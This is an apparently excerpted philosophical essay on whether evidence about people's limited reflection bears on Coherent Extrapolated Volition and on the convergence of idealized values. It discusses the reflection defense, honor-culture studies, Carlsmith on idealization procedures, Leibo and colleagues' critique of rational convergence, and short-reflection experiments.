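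Kneer and colleagues find a similar gap in the original argument. Its supporters assume that reflection changes people's answers and brings them closer to the standard philosophical view. If reflection changed nothing, hasty answers would be good evidence about careful ones. Kneer and colleagues tested the assumption by encouraging people to reflect briefly, and they found almost no effect.

The analogy between concepts and values works best for mistakes that people would recognize as their own. Kauppinen mentions people who forget to carry when they add large numbers. If someone shows them the error, they accept the correction and don't insist they were following some other rule. Fred's choice of the wrong box is this kind of mistake, so a survey that recorded it would be a poor guide to what he wants.

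The reflection defense works much less well as a reason to expect agreement. Kauppinen expects robust intuitions to match, at least in central cases, because people can't agree or disagree about anything unless they share concepts. This reason doesn't apply to values, because two people can have the same concepts of liberty and equality and still rank the two differently. A supporter of CEV who borrows the defense therefore can't use it to predict that different people's values will converge.

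Limited and idealized reflection are also supposed to uncover different things. For Kauppinen, dialogue reveals the rules that someone is already committed to. Ludwig says that mathematical training makes people more sensitive to the structure of concepts they already have, without giving them new ones. Idealized extrapolation, however, may give people new concepts and motives, as when the hunter-gatherer Fred learns enough to design an AI. His current commitments may not determine what he would value after learning that much.

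Finally, Kauppinen and Ludwig would both replace surveys with the reflection of philosophers, whose training or long experience with the language qualifies them to judge. Nobody has comparable access to what people would value at the ideal limit of reflection. Even after forty years of thought, a philosopher's opinion is still a product of limited reflection. An argument that dismisses surveys because limited reflection is irrelevant must therefore also dismiss philosophers' considered views about what ideal selves would value.

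### Thin and thick reflection

How well the reflection defense works depends on what counts as reflection. Kneer and colleagues call attentive, effortful thought "thin" reflection. Thicker kinds require more, such as dialogue (Kauppinen) or judgment that comes from conceptual competence alone (Ludwig). Kneer and colleagues tested only thin reflection and admit that thicker kinds might change people's answers, but they doubt that this possibility helps the defense.

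The more a notion of reflection demands, the less likely philosophers are to meet it themselves. Kneer and colleagues mention a famous case by the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he believes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. Readers judge that Smith's belief was true and justified but wasn't knowledge. They don't work through a series of similar cases first, and they compare this judgment with their others only afterwards, when they want to explain it. A standard that accepted only the results of a Socratic dialogue would therefore exclude Gettier's own judgment.

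Kneer and colleagues also object that Ludwig's definition of reflective judgment settles the dispute by stipulation. Many experiments examine how people respond to what a phrase suggests in conversation, beyond its literal meaning. Ludwig's definition excludes any judgment influenced by such suggestions, so these experiments count as studies of unreflective judgment whatever they find and however hard the participants thought. Kneer and colleagues would prefer to define reflection independently and then test whether it protects people from such influences.

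They also call the argument a bait and switch. Its first premise sounds right because nobody thinks philosophy should rest on gut reactions. It is much less obvious that philosophy should rest only on judgments of pure conceptual competence, and some philosophers deny that such judgments exist.

The objection about philosophers' actual practice doesn't apply to an openly hypothetical ideal. Yudkowsky never claimed that anyone reflects in the way CEV describes, so the fact that philosophers don't is no criticism of CEV. But supporters of a hypothetical ideal can't give examples of ideal judgments, whereas a philosopher who insists on careful judgments can produce some of those.

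Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, replies to philosophers who conjecture that anyone who reflected well enough would conclude that slavery is wrong. He doesn't deny the conjecture, but he thinks that at present we have no evidence for it of the kind a skeptic should accept. He gives the example of people who learn that a red light is shining on an object they had believed to be red. To defend their belief, they need evidence that someone with good eyesight would see the object as red in normal light, and it isn't enough to say that someone might.

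The other two objections apply to hypothetical ideals with little change. Much of idealization's appeal comes from small corrections like Fred's boxes and Lonnie's milk, and accepting those does not yet give someone a reason to defer to galaxy Joe. A theorist may also be tempted to stipulate that the order of arguments cannot influence ideal reflection. Path independence would then be true by definition, and every order effect in a laboratory would be an artifact of limitation, but the definition would not show that any process of reflection satisfies it.

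Kauppinen says that answers are more or less robust in practice, depending on how closely a conversation approaches the ideal one. If so, long and skillful dialogues are evidence about robust intuitions, and a researcher could hold several hundred of them and record the results, whether or not this counts as experimental philosophy. He warns that questioners may lead people towards their own opinions, but a researcher could check for this by using questioners who disagree with each other. If the ideal self is a patient, well-informed human being, the reflection defense therefore only calls for better studies. If the ideal self is galaxy Joe, the defense remains an obstacle, because nobody knows which changes to a conversation would bring its participants closer to him.

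### Explaining disagreement away

The second argument for irrelevance concerns moral disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), an entry last revised in March 2026, a moral disagreement is radical if it would persist in ideal circumstances. The entry takes these to be the most favorable circumstances that human inquirers could hope to achieve, which is a much more modest ideal than galaxy Joe. The argument runs:

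1. Existing disagreement counts against convergence only if it is radical.
2. Ignorance, self-interest, bias or a lack of systematic reflection explains most existing disagreement.
3. Ideal circumstances would remove all of these.
4. So existing disagreement is little or no evidence against convergence in ideal circumstances.

Moral realists developed most of the explanations in the second premise, because they need to say why people disagree about facts that everyone is supposed to be able to discover. The entry describes several. Richard Boyd points to disagreement about non-moral facts, as when people differ over the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. Russ Shafer-Landau suggests that self-interest makes people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do, which could be why people disagree more in ethics than in fields where they have less at stake.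 Michael Smith compares the causes of moral disagreement to the distorting factors behind disputes in science. David Brink emphasizes that most people have never tried to make their moral views systematic and coherent. Some disagreements may also be only apparent. For example, two societies that differ over polygamy might be applying the same basic principles in different conditions.

Derek Parfit attributed disagreement among ethicists to the youth of their subject. He argued in 1984 that people had pursued moral reasoning independently of religion for only a short time, so it was premature to conclude from this disagreement that there are no moral truths. In his view, religion had held back ethics much as it held back empirical research before the scientific revolution. It was therefore not irrational to hope that ethics would converge as the sciences have.

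The youth of ethics supports only this modest conclusion. The short record of secular ethics is equally weak evidence for and against eventual agreement. The argument also needs some idea of how much time would be enough, since otherwise someone could repeat it in every century.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which requires that ignorance or self-interest actually cause a given disagreement, not merely that one of them could.

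### The culture of honor

One way to challenge the premise is to find a disagreement that none of these causes seems to explain. Richard Brandt tried this in the 1950s among the Hopi people of the American Southwest. Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would account for this, such as a belief that animals feel no pain or are rewarded in an afterlife. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference of attitude.

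John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich based a similar argument on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. In a culture of honor, a man has to answer an insult, with violence if necessary, because a reputation for weakness invites attack. Nisbett and Cohen think that herders from remote parts of Britain brought such a culture to the American South. Herds are easy to steal, and remote country had little law enforcement to protect them. Herding has since almost disappeared from the South, but Nisbett and Cohen argue that the culture persists among white southerners.

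The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, an entry that Doris and Stich wrote with two colleagues, reports that white men in the South are much more likely than those elsewhere to be involved in homicides that result from arguments, but no more likely to be involved in homicides during robberies and other felonies. It also cites surveys in which white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts.

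In a field experiment, the researchers also wrote to hundreds of employers in the name of a job applicant with a single conviction. In one version of the letter, he had killed a man in a fight after the man announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at him and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but the two groups treated the thief alike.

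In a laboratory experiment at the University of Michigan, an assistant in a corridor bumped into white male students from the American South and North and insulted them. Levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by about 85% in the southerners and 35% in the northerners. Testosterone rose by about 14% and 5%, respectively. Without the insult, the two groups differed little.

The hormone results show that insults upset the southern students more, which could be true even if everyone agreed about how a man ought to respond. The letters are better evidence of a moral difference, because the employers were responding to someone else's violence and had nothing obvious to gain from leniency. Doris and colleagues use the letters to answer the appeal to self-interest, because southerners seem willing to apply the code of honor to everyone in similar circumstances. Doris and colleagues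 also find it hard to imagine a non-moral fact that would settle the dispute, since people in both regions would agree that the applicant's rival had insulted him, and they know of no evidence that southerners have a cognitive impairment that would explain their attitudes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*, they add that northerners and southerners now live in similar economic conditions, so they are probably not applying the same values to different circumstances.

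Doris and colleagues conclude that the difference might well persist in ideal conditions. They call this conclusion tentative because they discuss only a few studies and have not considered every way of explaining the difference away. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that the data show different degrees of disapproval and no real moral disagreement. They prefer an example from the Mexican state of Chiapas, where rural Mayan people judged harmful actions no worse than equally harmful failures to act. Urban Mayan people nearby judged the actions substantially worse, as did Western internet users.

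*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes Nisbett and Cohen's account of honor as a deterrent and describes it as a system for regulating competitions for prestige. On this view, the norms of honor differ radically from liberal ones, but their lasting appeal suggests pluralism, the view that more than one set of values can be sound. Realism could still be true if pluralism is, but pluralism would help CEV much less, because people might still want different things after unlimited reflection.

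None of these studies gave anyone more time to reflect, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Brink could reply that neither the southern nor the northern employers had tried to fit their views about insults together with everything else they believed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement accepts that the data do not rule this out. Doris and colleagues concede that southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence the code causes. Southerners might also decide that honor is worth the violence. Doris and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts the change, but a prediction that the difference would last also needs support, and a study of unreflective attitudes provides only a little. The research makes self-interest and ignorance poor explanations of this disagreement, but it hardly tests whether lack of reflection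 explains it.

### Can ignorance explain moral disagreement?

Smyth criticizes the most popular explanation, ignorance of non-moral facts. He quotes Ralph Wedgwood, who traces Aristotle's defense of slavery to the false belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their interest. If Wedgwood is right, Aristotle shared our underlying moral principle and was wrong only about the facts.

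Smyth replies that many apparently factual beliefs are really moral beliefs. Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was addressing Jews, so he presumably thought they were intelligent enough to follow him. He doubted their humanity because they denied that Jesus was the son of God. Similarly, in disputes about abortion, people often decide who counts as a person partly on moral grounds.

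Even when people genuinely hold a factual belief, they may have formed it after the attitude it seems to support. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches may say that they spread disease, but would probably still want them gone after learning that they don't. Smyth thinks that most views about the death penalty are similar. People cite its effect on crime, but he doubts that many would change sides if they learned they were wrong about it. He cites research finding that emotions such as the desire for retribution underlie their opinions.

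To show the scale of the problem, Smyth supposes that gut feeling explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual beliefs explain the other 25%. The chance that gut feeling explains both of two randomly chosen moral beliefs is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance that factual beliefs explain both is about 6%, so ignorance would definitely account for only 6% of disagreements. The remaining 38% are mixed. He chose the 75% for illustration, drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that intuition drives the great majority of moral judgments. The calculation also treats the two sides of a disagreement as independent. People who argue about a disputed fact may both hold their moral views because of what they believe about it, which would raise the 6% figure.

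The cause of a belief also doesn't determine what would happen to it under idealization. Someone might adopt a moral view because of a factual error and keep it after learning the truth, just as Brandt thought some desires acquired early in life would survive any amount of information. Someone else might adopt a view out of disgust and abandon it years later because of an argument. So even if Smyth is right that ignorance causes little moral disagreement, full information might remove more or less of that disagreement than his figures suggest.

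Smyth limits his argument to actual people in favorable conditions, and says that actual diversity is "no evidence whatsoever" for or against diversity among ideal reasoners. He therefore accepts the irrelevance claim for a self like galaxy Joe, though he attacks one of the main defenses of it for people like us.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the extent of radical disagreement as essentially an empirical question on which any confident estimate may seem premature. Researchers would first need to agree on which shortcomings ideal circumstances remove. Many philosophers regard the influence of emotion as a distortion, while others think emotions can help people see what matters. A researcher who counts anger as a distortion might well predict a different outcome for a dispute about honor than one who does not. Lack of reflection is just as hard to assess, because descriptions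 of reflective equilibrium are too vague to show whether someone has reached it competently. This uncertainty counts against confident pessimism and equally against Boyd's expectation that agreement about the facts would end almost all everyday moral disputes.

### The cost of the irrelevance claim

Someone who hopes for convergence could avoid all these difficulties by holding that nothing observed in limited human beings is evidence about idealized reflection. That would rule out citing disagreement against convergence, however long it lasted, but it would also rule out citing the abolition of slavery, the spread of equal rights, or a consensus among people who had deliberated for a week as support.

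Doris and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams. She argues that actions and words get their meaning from their culture, so outsiders can't be certain that two cultures disagree about the same thing. Doris and colleagues answer that if this problem can't be overcome, realists can't appeal to observation any more than their opponents can.

Kauppinen still treats convergence among people with ordinary minds as evidence about where careful thought leads. To show that dialogue and reflection make progress, he describes a debate that began in the 1930s about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate people. By his account, both sides now largely accept that such judgments usually do, and that depressed or weak-willed people can sincerely make them without being moved to act.

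Limitations can produce agreement as well as disagreement. People can agree because they share a false belief, an upbringing or an interest, and idealization might remove any of these. Smyth observes that support for slavery was almost universal across cultures before 1700. A survey in 1600 would have found a broad moral consensus that later generations rejected. This is a problem for any supporter of convergence who would count agreement and ignore disagreement on the grounds that errors drive people apart while good reasoning brings them together. Observed agreement needs the same scrutiny as observed disagreement before anyone projects it to the ideal limit.

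Some realists can give up on convergence. Shafer-Landau, for example, holds that disagreement does not threaten realism, since there could be moral facts that people never agree about. But CEV depends on convergence, and if no observation bears on whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree, its designers could not use evidence to estimate whether the AI would find enough agreement to act.

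## Arguments that limited reflection is relevant to the ideal

Evidence about actual people can bear on the ideal limit by indicating what it is or by revealing facts that help determine it. Suppose a family wonders who will inherit a house. The owner's fondness for one niece is a sign that she will get it, while the owner's signature on a will leaving it to her helps make it hers. A relative who has read the will doesn't have to guess from the owner's fondness.

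What people think after an hour's reflection may be evidence of what they would think after unlimited reflection. But their present wishes about how to reflect may also help determine which process counts as ideal. The reflection defense and the arguments about moral disagreement dispute only whether people's actual attitudes are evidence of their idealized ones. Even if those arguments succeeded, actual attitudes could still be part of what makes one outcome the ideal one.

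### Findings as signs

A finding supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that people's values would converge at the ideal limit and that they would not. She has people think about a moral question for five minutes, and their answers don't change. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.8 if their values would converge and 0.9 if they would not. These numbers are invented, but it makes sense for them to be close, because we wouldn't expect much change in five minutes under either hypothesis. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of non-convergence rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

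A different study could be much more informative. The table adds an invented study in which people discuss a question for two years.

| Finding | Probability if people would converge | Probability if they would not | New probability of non-convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change after five minutes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Some change after five minutes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement as wide as ever after two years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
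| Disagreement narrower after two years | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Repeating a weak study adds less evidence than it would if the repetitions were independent. With these numbers, twelve independent five-minute studies that all found no change would also bring the probability to 0.80. But if five minutes is too short to change anyone's mind in the first study, it is probably too short in the other eleven.

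A finite record can be much more probable on one hypothesis than on another, even though it is compatible with any limit. In the urn model, for instance, a large gap between the red-first and blue-first halves at step 100 would strongly favor process A over process B, but no earlier observation could favor B over C. Anyone who says that limited reflection is completely irrelevant to the ideal is making the strong claim that all the serious hypotheses about the ideal are related like B and C, and that claim needs its own argument.

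A critic can more easily defend the claim that the probabilities are nearly the same. Suppose the critic thinks that people fail to agree mainly because they forget most of what they hear. Even assuming that people would converge if they had perfect memories, the critic might put the probability that they still disagree after two years at 0.7 instead of 0.2. The finding would then raise the probability of non-convergence only to 0.53, no more than the five-minute study did. The relevance of a finding therefore depends heavily on whether it results from human limitations, and on whether the ideal is a patient human or galaxy Joe.

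### Why a subjectivist would idealize

Whether actual attitudes can help determine the ideal depends on the reason for idealizing. Moral realists can treat informed attitudes as a better guide to an independent truth, but idealizing subjectivists need some other reason to prefer them.

One reason to idealize is that people would otherwise be infallible about ethics. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, criticizes the view that something is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view, nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless, because whatever you thought would already be right for you. This is a good reason to let value differ from people's attitudes, but it doesn't show how much they differ or in which direction.

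David Enoch argued in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize. His example of the watch addresses only one of the reasons they might give. As Sobel summarizes the rest of the argument, Enoch grants that informed desires match our judgments about what is good for people much better than actual desires do. For example, a woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart although the marriage would make her miserable. But Enoch replies that many theories could be adjusted to give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favor.

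The philosopher David Lewis suggested another possible reason to idealize, which is that people already do so when they justify their choices, for instance by imagining an option more fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that his argument doesn't affect subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. He thinks other subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, which give implausible results, but no reason to rely on idealized desires, which give better ones.

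Sobel's reply develops the idea that information shows people what their options are really like. If the woman's desire would disappear once she understood the marriage, then in one sense she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the actual one. Subjectivists who hold that things are good for people because they want them therefore have a reason within their own view to count desires that respond to the true nature of their objects. Sobel also denies that actual desires are the default. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and the preference they form after hearing the answer doesn't feel alien to them. A theorist who wanted to rig the results would also be unlikely to choose an idealized self whose desires nobody can know.

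Enoch answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey has argued that subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

If Sobel is right, his reason supports some of the improvements in CEV much better than others. It clearly supports telling Fred which box holds the diamond. It supports removing Fred's hatred of Steve only if the hatred keeps him from seeing what killing Steve would be like, and giving him a larger brain only if he needs one to understand his options.

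Ordinary experience is sometimes very good evidence of idealized values. Sobel points out that in matters of taste, people often already have the informed point of view. Someone who has eaten several flavors of ice cream under fair conditions is close to being their own ideal judge, so a researcher who asks for their favorite hardly needs to extrapolate. The same is not true of choices between whole lives. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could accurately experience all their possible first kisses, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as a person who had never kissed anyone. What the informed self knows would then depend on the order of its experiences, even if it had unlimited time.

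### Three ways to choose the procedure

Even a subjectivist with a good reason to idealize has to choose a procedure. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written the goal "maximize paperclips" into one part of its software. Engineers could make Clippy more intelligent and check that the goal stayed the same. Human minds have no such part. A person's values are a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits, which the procedure is supposed to turn into something definite. So a theorist can't pick the right procedure by checking which one leaves the person's values unchanged.

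Some procedures, such as brainwashing, obviously don't qualify. Others are harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks the book would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. Carlsmith considers three ways to settle questions such as whether her ideal self should read it.

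A theorist could choose the idealization procedure without reference to the person's attitudes. Carlsmith finds full information the most appealing candidate, because a fully informed person isn't missing any facts. But full information wouldn't resolve a conflict between two things that someone wants for their own sake. If people can't work out what to want from some of the facts, they can't work it out from all of them. The theorist will have to add more requirements, such as that the ideal self be empathetic or decide when calm, and each contains a hidden value judgment. Someone who uses reflective equilibrium must likewise decide how much an elegant principle counts against a strong intuition. Unlike scientists, subjectivists can't check such choices against results.

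The theorist could instead appeal to the person's actual attitudes and use whichever procedure the person trusts. CEV partly does this, because it relies on what kind of people we now wish we were. But attitudes about procedures can conflict with each other, just as other attitudes do. A group that can't agree on how to vote isn't helped by being told to vote on it using the best method. It is also unclear why attitudes about procedures should have priority. Fred hates Steve and wishes that he didn't. Both are desires, so Carlsmith would ask why the wish should automatically override the hatred.

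Another problem is that if people's actual attitudes fix the procedure, people can't be wrong about it, even though idealization was attractive because it allowed people to be wrong about their values. Yet someone who learned that their favorite method of reflection would make them give up a value they cherish might well distrust the method. Others might prefer a method that locks in their present beliefs before they have learned much, and we are inclined to say that they wouldn't choose it if they knew better.

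A third approach is to use the procedure that the person would choose after idealization. But the theorist must then say which idealization, and answering "the one they would choose after idealization" would be circular. Requiring that the procedure lead people to endorse it doesn't help much, because endorsement doesn't distinguish insight from brainwashing. A captor who brainwashed someone into maximizing paperclips could easily make them describe the experience as seeing the light. Having other idealized selves check each step only postpones the problem, because their checks could contain mistakes too. Carlsmith looks for a mixture of actual and idealized attitudes that would avoid both sets of problems, but he doesn't find one that seems non-arbitrary.

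### When people's wishes about reflection conflict

If the right procedure for reflection doesn't depend on people's attitudes, experiments can provide only evidence of where it would lead. But if people's actual attitudes determine which procedure is right, a researcher who asks people how they want to reflect is studying something that partly determines the ideal.

A researcher asks the altruist whether her ideal self should know every relevant truth, and she says yes. A week later, the researcher asks whether her ideal self should avoid influences that would destroy her concern for other people, and she also says yes. These answers conflict, because learning every relevant truth includes reading the novel, which would destroy that concern. Her first answer leads to an egoist and her second to an altruist. If she has no further attitude that ranks the two answers, no fact about her makes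 either of these people her ideal self.

The argument has this form:

1. A person's ideal values are the result of whichever procedure their actual attitudes favor.
2. This person's actual attitudes don't favor any one procedure.
3. The procedures they leave open lead to different values.
4. So this person has no single set of ideal values.

The first premise is philosophical, but researchers can test the second today without assuming anything about what happens after a thousand years of thought. This is why unstable or conflicting preferences about how to reflect are direct evidence that the ideal is indeterminate. The third premise does require a prediction, because the conflict wouldn't matter if every way of reflecting led to the same values. Nobody has followed such reflection to its end, so we don't know whether a person who favors principles over intuitions one day, and intuitions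 over principles the next, would reach different values by the two routes.

Direct evidence can still contain errors. Someone who gives two different answers may have misread a question, or may have a settled view that they express badly when tired. The researcher could ask which answer they stand by. But Carlsmith imagines a man named Bob, whose choice of procedure depends on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he has read certain books. When someone asks Bob which of these versions of himself to trust, his answer also depends on the weather. The theorist then has none of Bob's actual attitudes left to appeal to.

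A supporter of idealization might say that Bob wavers only because his reflection is limited, and that he would stop if he thought for long enough. That may be true, but it replaces Bob's actual attitudes with idealized ones. The supporter then needs to say which idealization to use, since different ones might lead Bob to settle on different answers. Stable answers wouldn't prove that someone has a determinate ideal either. A person who always says they want to reflect "in the wisest way" is consistent but leaves almost everything about the ideal open.

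### What an extrapolating AI could learn from and who would judge it

Anyone who tried to build an AI that extrapolates people's values would need evidence from people with limited time and knowledge, however weak philosophers thought that evidence was. Such people produced everything the AI could use to learn about human values, including their writing, choices and regrets.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes an old problem in AI safety that shows how much can be learned from human text. Researchers once thought it would be hard to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. Language models have learned from huge amounts of human text that a cellphone is more likely to belong to someone. Human text also contains many accounts of people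 who changed their minds, and a system could start from these to predict how Fred would change his.

A superintelligent AI might not rely on such accounts, since it could study people's brains and run the idealization itself. But it would still start from people with limited knowledge and reasoning, and it would need to know which changes to their minds count as improvements. If nothing about actual people indicated which changes those are, nobody could predict the results of CEV or build it.

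People would also have to judge the result, and they could check only wishes close to those of their present selves. Leibo and colleagues point out that people sometimes invent new forms of valid argument and sometimes new ways to reach the conclusion they wanted. An outsider who can't assess the reasoning can't tell the two apart, because in both cases some limited audience accepts the argument and others reject it. People would justifiably be suspicious of an AI that announced humanity's idealized values based on reasoning nobody could follow, even if it was right.

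This makes evidence about limited reflection indispensable, but it doesn't make the evidence reliable. Even if researchers have nothing better to use, it may lead them to the wrong conclusions about idealized values.

### Leibo and colleagues on the hidden endpoint

Actual attitudes are also relevant if no hidden endpoint of reflection has authority over them. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in two papers that none does. In 2024, they objected that CEV treats humanity's many moral disagreements as results of misunderstanding, lack of time or computing power, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They would rather ask how societies hold together when people disagree about fundamental values and argument can't resolve the disagreement.

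In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the assumption that rational agents with ample time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, will ultimately reach a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. The quilt comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that moral progress was more like sewing a quilt than like seeing something true and deep more clearly. The stitches represent courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a case may obey the judge without sharing the judge's values, because the process seems legitimate or because the police would enforce the ruling. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to follow the norms of the communities that use them,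 with many overlapping authorities instead of one.

On this view, people's present disagreements matter in themselves, because they are what an AI has to deal with. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that reflection would uncover a moral core that everyone shares. People absorb widely shared rules and local ones together as they grow up, and breaking either kind feels equally wrong, so they can't tell by introspection which are which. For comparison, the paper cites research on traditional technology, which people can use successfully without knowing why it works.

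Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom with Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can keep or replace to obtain different but equally consistent geometries. This freedom has a limit, because the shape of the Earth doesn't depend on which axioms geometers choose. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a plane and to more than that on a sphere. For a triangle of one square kilometer on the Earth's surface, the difference is just over a millionth of a degree, while for a triangle that covers an eighth of the globe it is 90 degrees. Similarly, once someone has specified a procedure of reflection, whether people who went through it would agree is a matter of fact, though a short study may show only a tiny part of the procedure's effect, as a small triangle shows only a tiny part of the Earth's curvature.

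To some extent Leibo and colleagues accept this, since they say that researchers should study convergence instead of assuming it. They add that some disagreements persist when people have more education, information and time to think. They treat this as a sign that people would still disagree after idealization, but the works they cite are weak evidence for that. Among other works, they cite Jesse Graham and colleagues' finding that liberals and conservatives rely on different moral foundations, and Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's research on motivated reasoning in politics. Graham and colleagues' finding describes people as they are, and motivated reasoning is a failing that idealization would remove. Someone who expects people to converge at the ideal limit would therefore have expected both results.

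Supporters of CEV can also reply that it already allows for lasting disagreement, since the definition the 2024 paper quotes covers our wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information and discussion might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Both sides therefore agree that both kinds of disagreement exist but differ about how common each is, and evidence about reflection could help settle that question.

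A deeper difficulty for Leibo and colleagues is how to criticize existing norms. They say their view isn't relativism, because researchers can rigorously study which institutions prevent destructive conflict. But a society can be both stable and unjust. They acknowledge that many people once considered slavery appropriate, and that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilize bad behavior. A reformer in such a society can't appeal to norms that don't exist yet. The reformer can ask slaveholders what they would think if they fully understood what enslaved people endure, but this question already idealizes the slaveholders' values a little.

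Leibo and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that the search for a single true set of values could become coercive. Carlsmith's discussion explains how this could happen. If every complete description of an ideal procedure contains hidden value judgments, whoever writes the description can favor their own values while claiming only to remove other people's mistakes.

### Tolerance and partial agreement

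The idealizer could still hope that every reasonable procedure leads to roughly the same values, so that the choice of procedure doesn't matter. Carlsmith agrees that this would be convenient. He also offers a reply in case procedures lead to different values, which is that the idealizer can tolerate some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald.

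Carlsmith's possible idealized selves might disagree about a lot, but he doubts that many of them would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If so, devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake by the standards of nearly all of them. Similarly, people who can't agree on the best voting method can still agree to reject one that would be terrible for everyone. His idealized selves might also all be better guides than his present self.

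Suppose that five acceptable procedures would lead someone to give people not yet born a weight of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no fact about whether this person's ideal weight is above 0.5, because the procedures disagree. But it is definitely above 0.2, and if the person now gives future people a weight of 0.1, every procedure would increase it. Evidence could support a claim about the direction of change more easily than a claim about the exact endpoint. To be confident about the direction, though, we would need reason to think that no acceptable procedure leads the other way. Brainwashing could produce a weight of zero, so someone still has to make a value judgment about which procedures are acceptable.

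One possible argument is that betting on convergence is always rational. If all procedures agree, a person who follows them gains, and if they don't, the person loses nothing because every outcome is equally good. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this holds only for people who are very unsure what they value. Someone with firm convictions could lose a cause they consider worth fighting for and get only the somewhat arbitrary result of one procedure. How much a person should risk on idealization would then depend on how sure they already are of their values, which is another fact about their actual attitudes.

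Carlsmith doesn't think that convergence would settle the matter either. One of his friends was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that his friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every idealization procedure led to it. If so, people who could predict the ideal limit perfectly would still have to decide whether to accept it.

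## Experiments that add seconds or minutes of thought

The simplest experiments on reflection give some people a little more time, or a stronger reason to think, and compare their answers with everyone else's. A minute or two is enough to test three of the four claims behind the hope for convergence. If the average answer changes, reflection is changing people's views. If a pause makes answers depend less on the order of the cases, that is evidence for path independence, and if answers become more alike, people are converging. These studies are too short to test the fourth claim, that views settle.

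### Delays, payments and puzzles

Kneer and colleagues tried four common ways of encouraging thought. Some participants could not answer until 40 or 60 seconds had passed, about twice as long as a leisurely reading would take. Others read that a correct answer would double their pay. A third group learned in advance that they would have to explain their answers in detail, and a fourth first solved a mathematical puzzle, which is supposed to make people think more analytically. A control group just read the case and answered. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whose basic pay was 20 to 50 cents.

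The cases concern knowledge, belief and what names refer to, not morals. In the table, p is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if encouragement had no effect.

| Case | Question | People | Delay | Effect of encouraging reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago | Does she know the time? | 179 | 40 seconds | None detected (p = 0.36) |
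| The same case again, with only the payment, reasons and control groups | The same | 264 | None | Answers differed between groups (p = 0.017) |
| Kate gives the right date in an exam without much conviction | Does she know it, or believe it? | 385 | 60 seconds | None detected (p = 0.86) |
| A film executive adopts a profitable policy without caring how it affects the films' quality | Did he know, or believe, that it would make them better or worse? | 701 | 40 seconds | None detected (p = 0.85) |
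| Gödel stole his theorem from Schmidt | Whom does "Gödel" refer to? | 274 | 60 seconds | None detected (p = 0.28) |

Most philosophers say that Wanda doesn't know the time, because she is right only by luck. When Kneer and colleagues ran her case again, promising people payment made them less likely to agree with the philosophers. People required to give reasons were also less likely to agree, but that difference on its own could easily be chance (p = 0.15). In the first run, both conditions had seemed to have the opposite effect, and the researchers have no better explanation for the reversal than random variation.

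They also looked at people who took their time without any encouragement, and at people who said on a questionnaire that they like analytical thinking. Neither group gave systematically different answers from everyone else.

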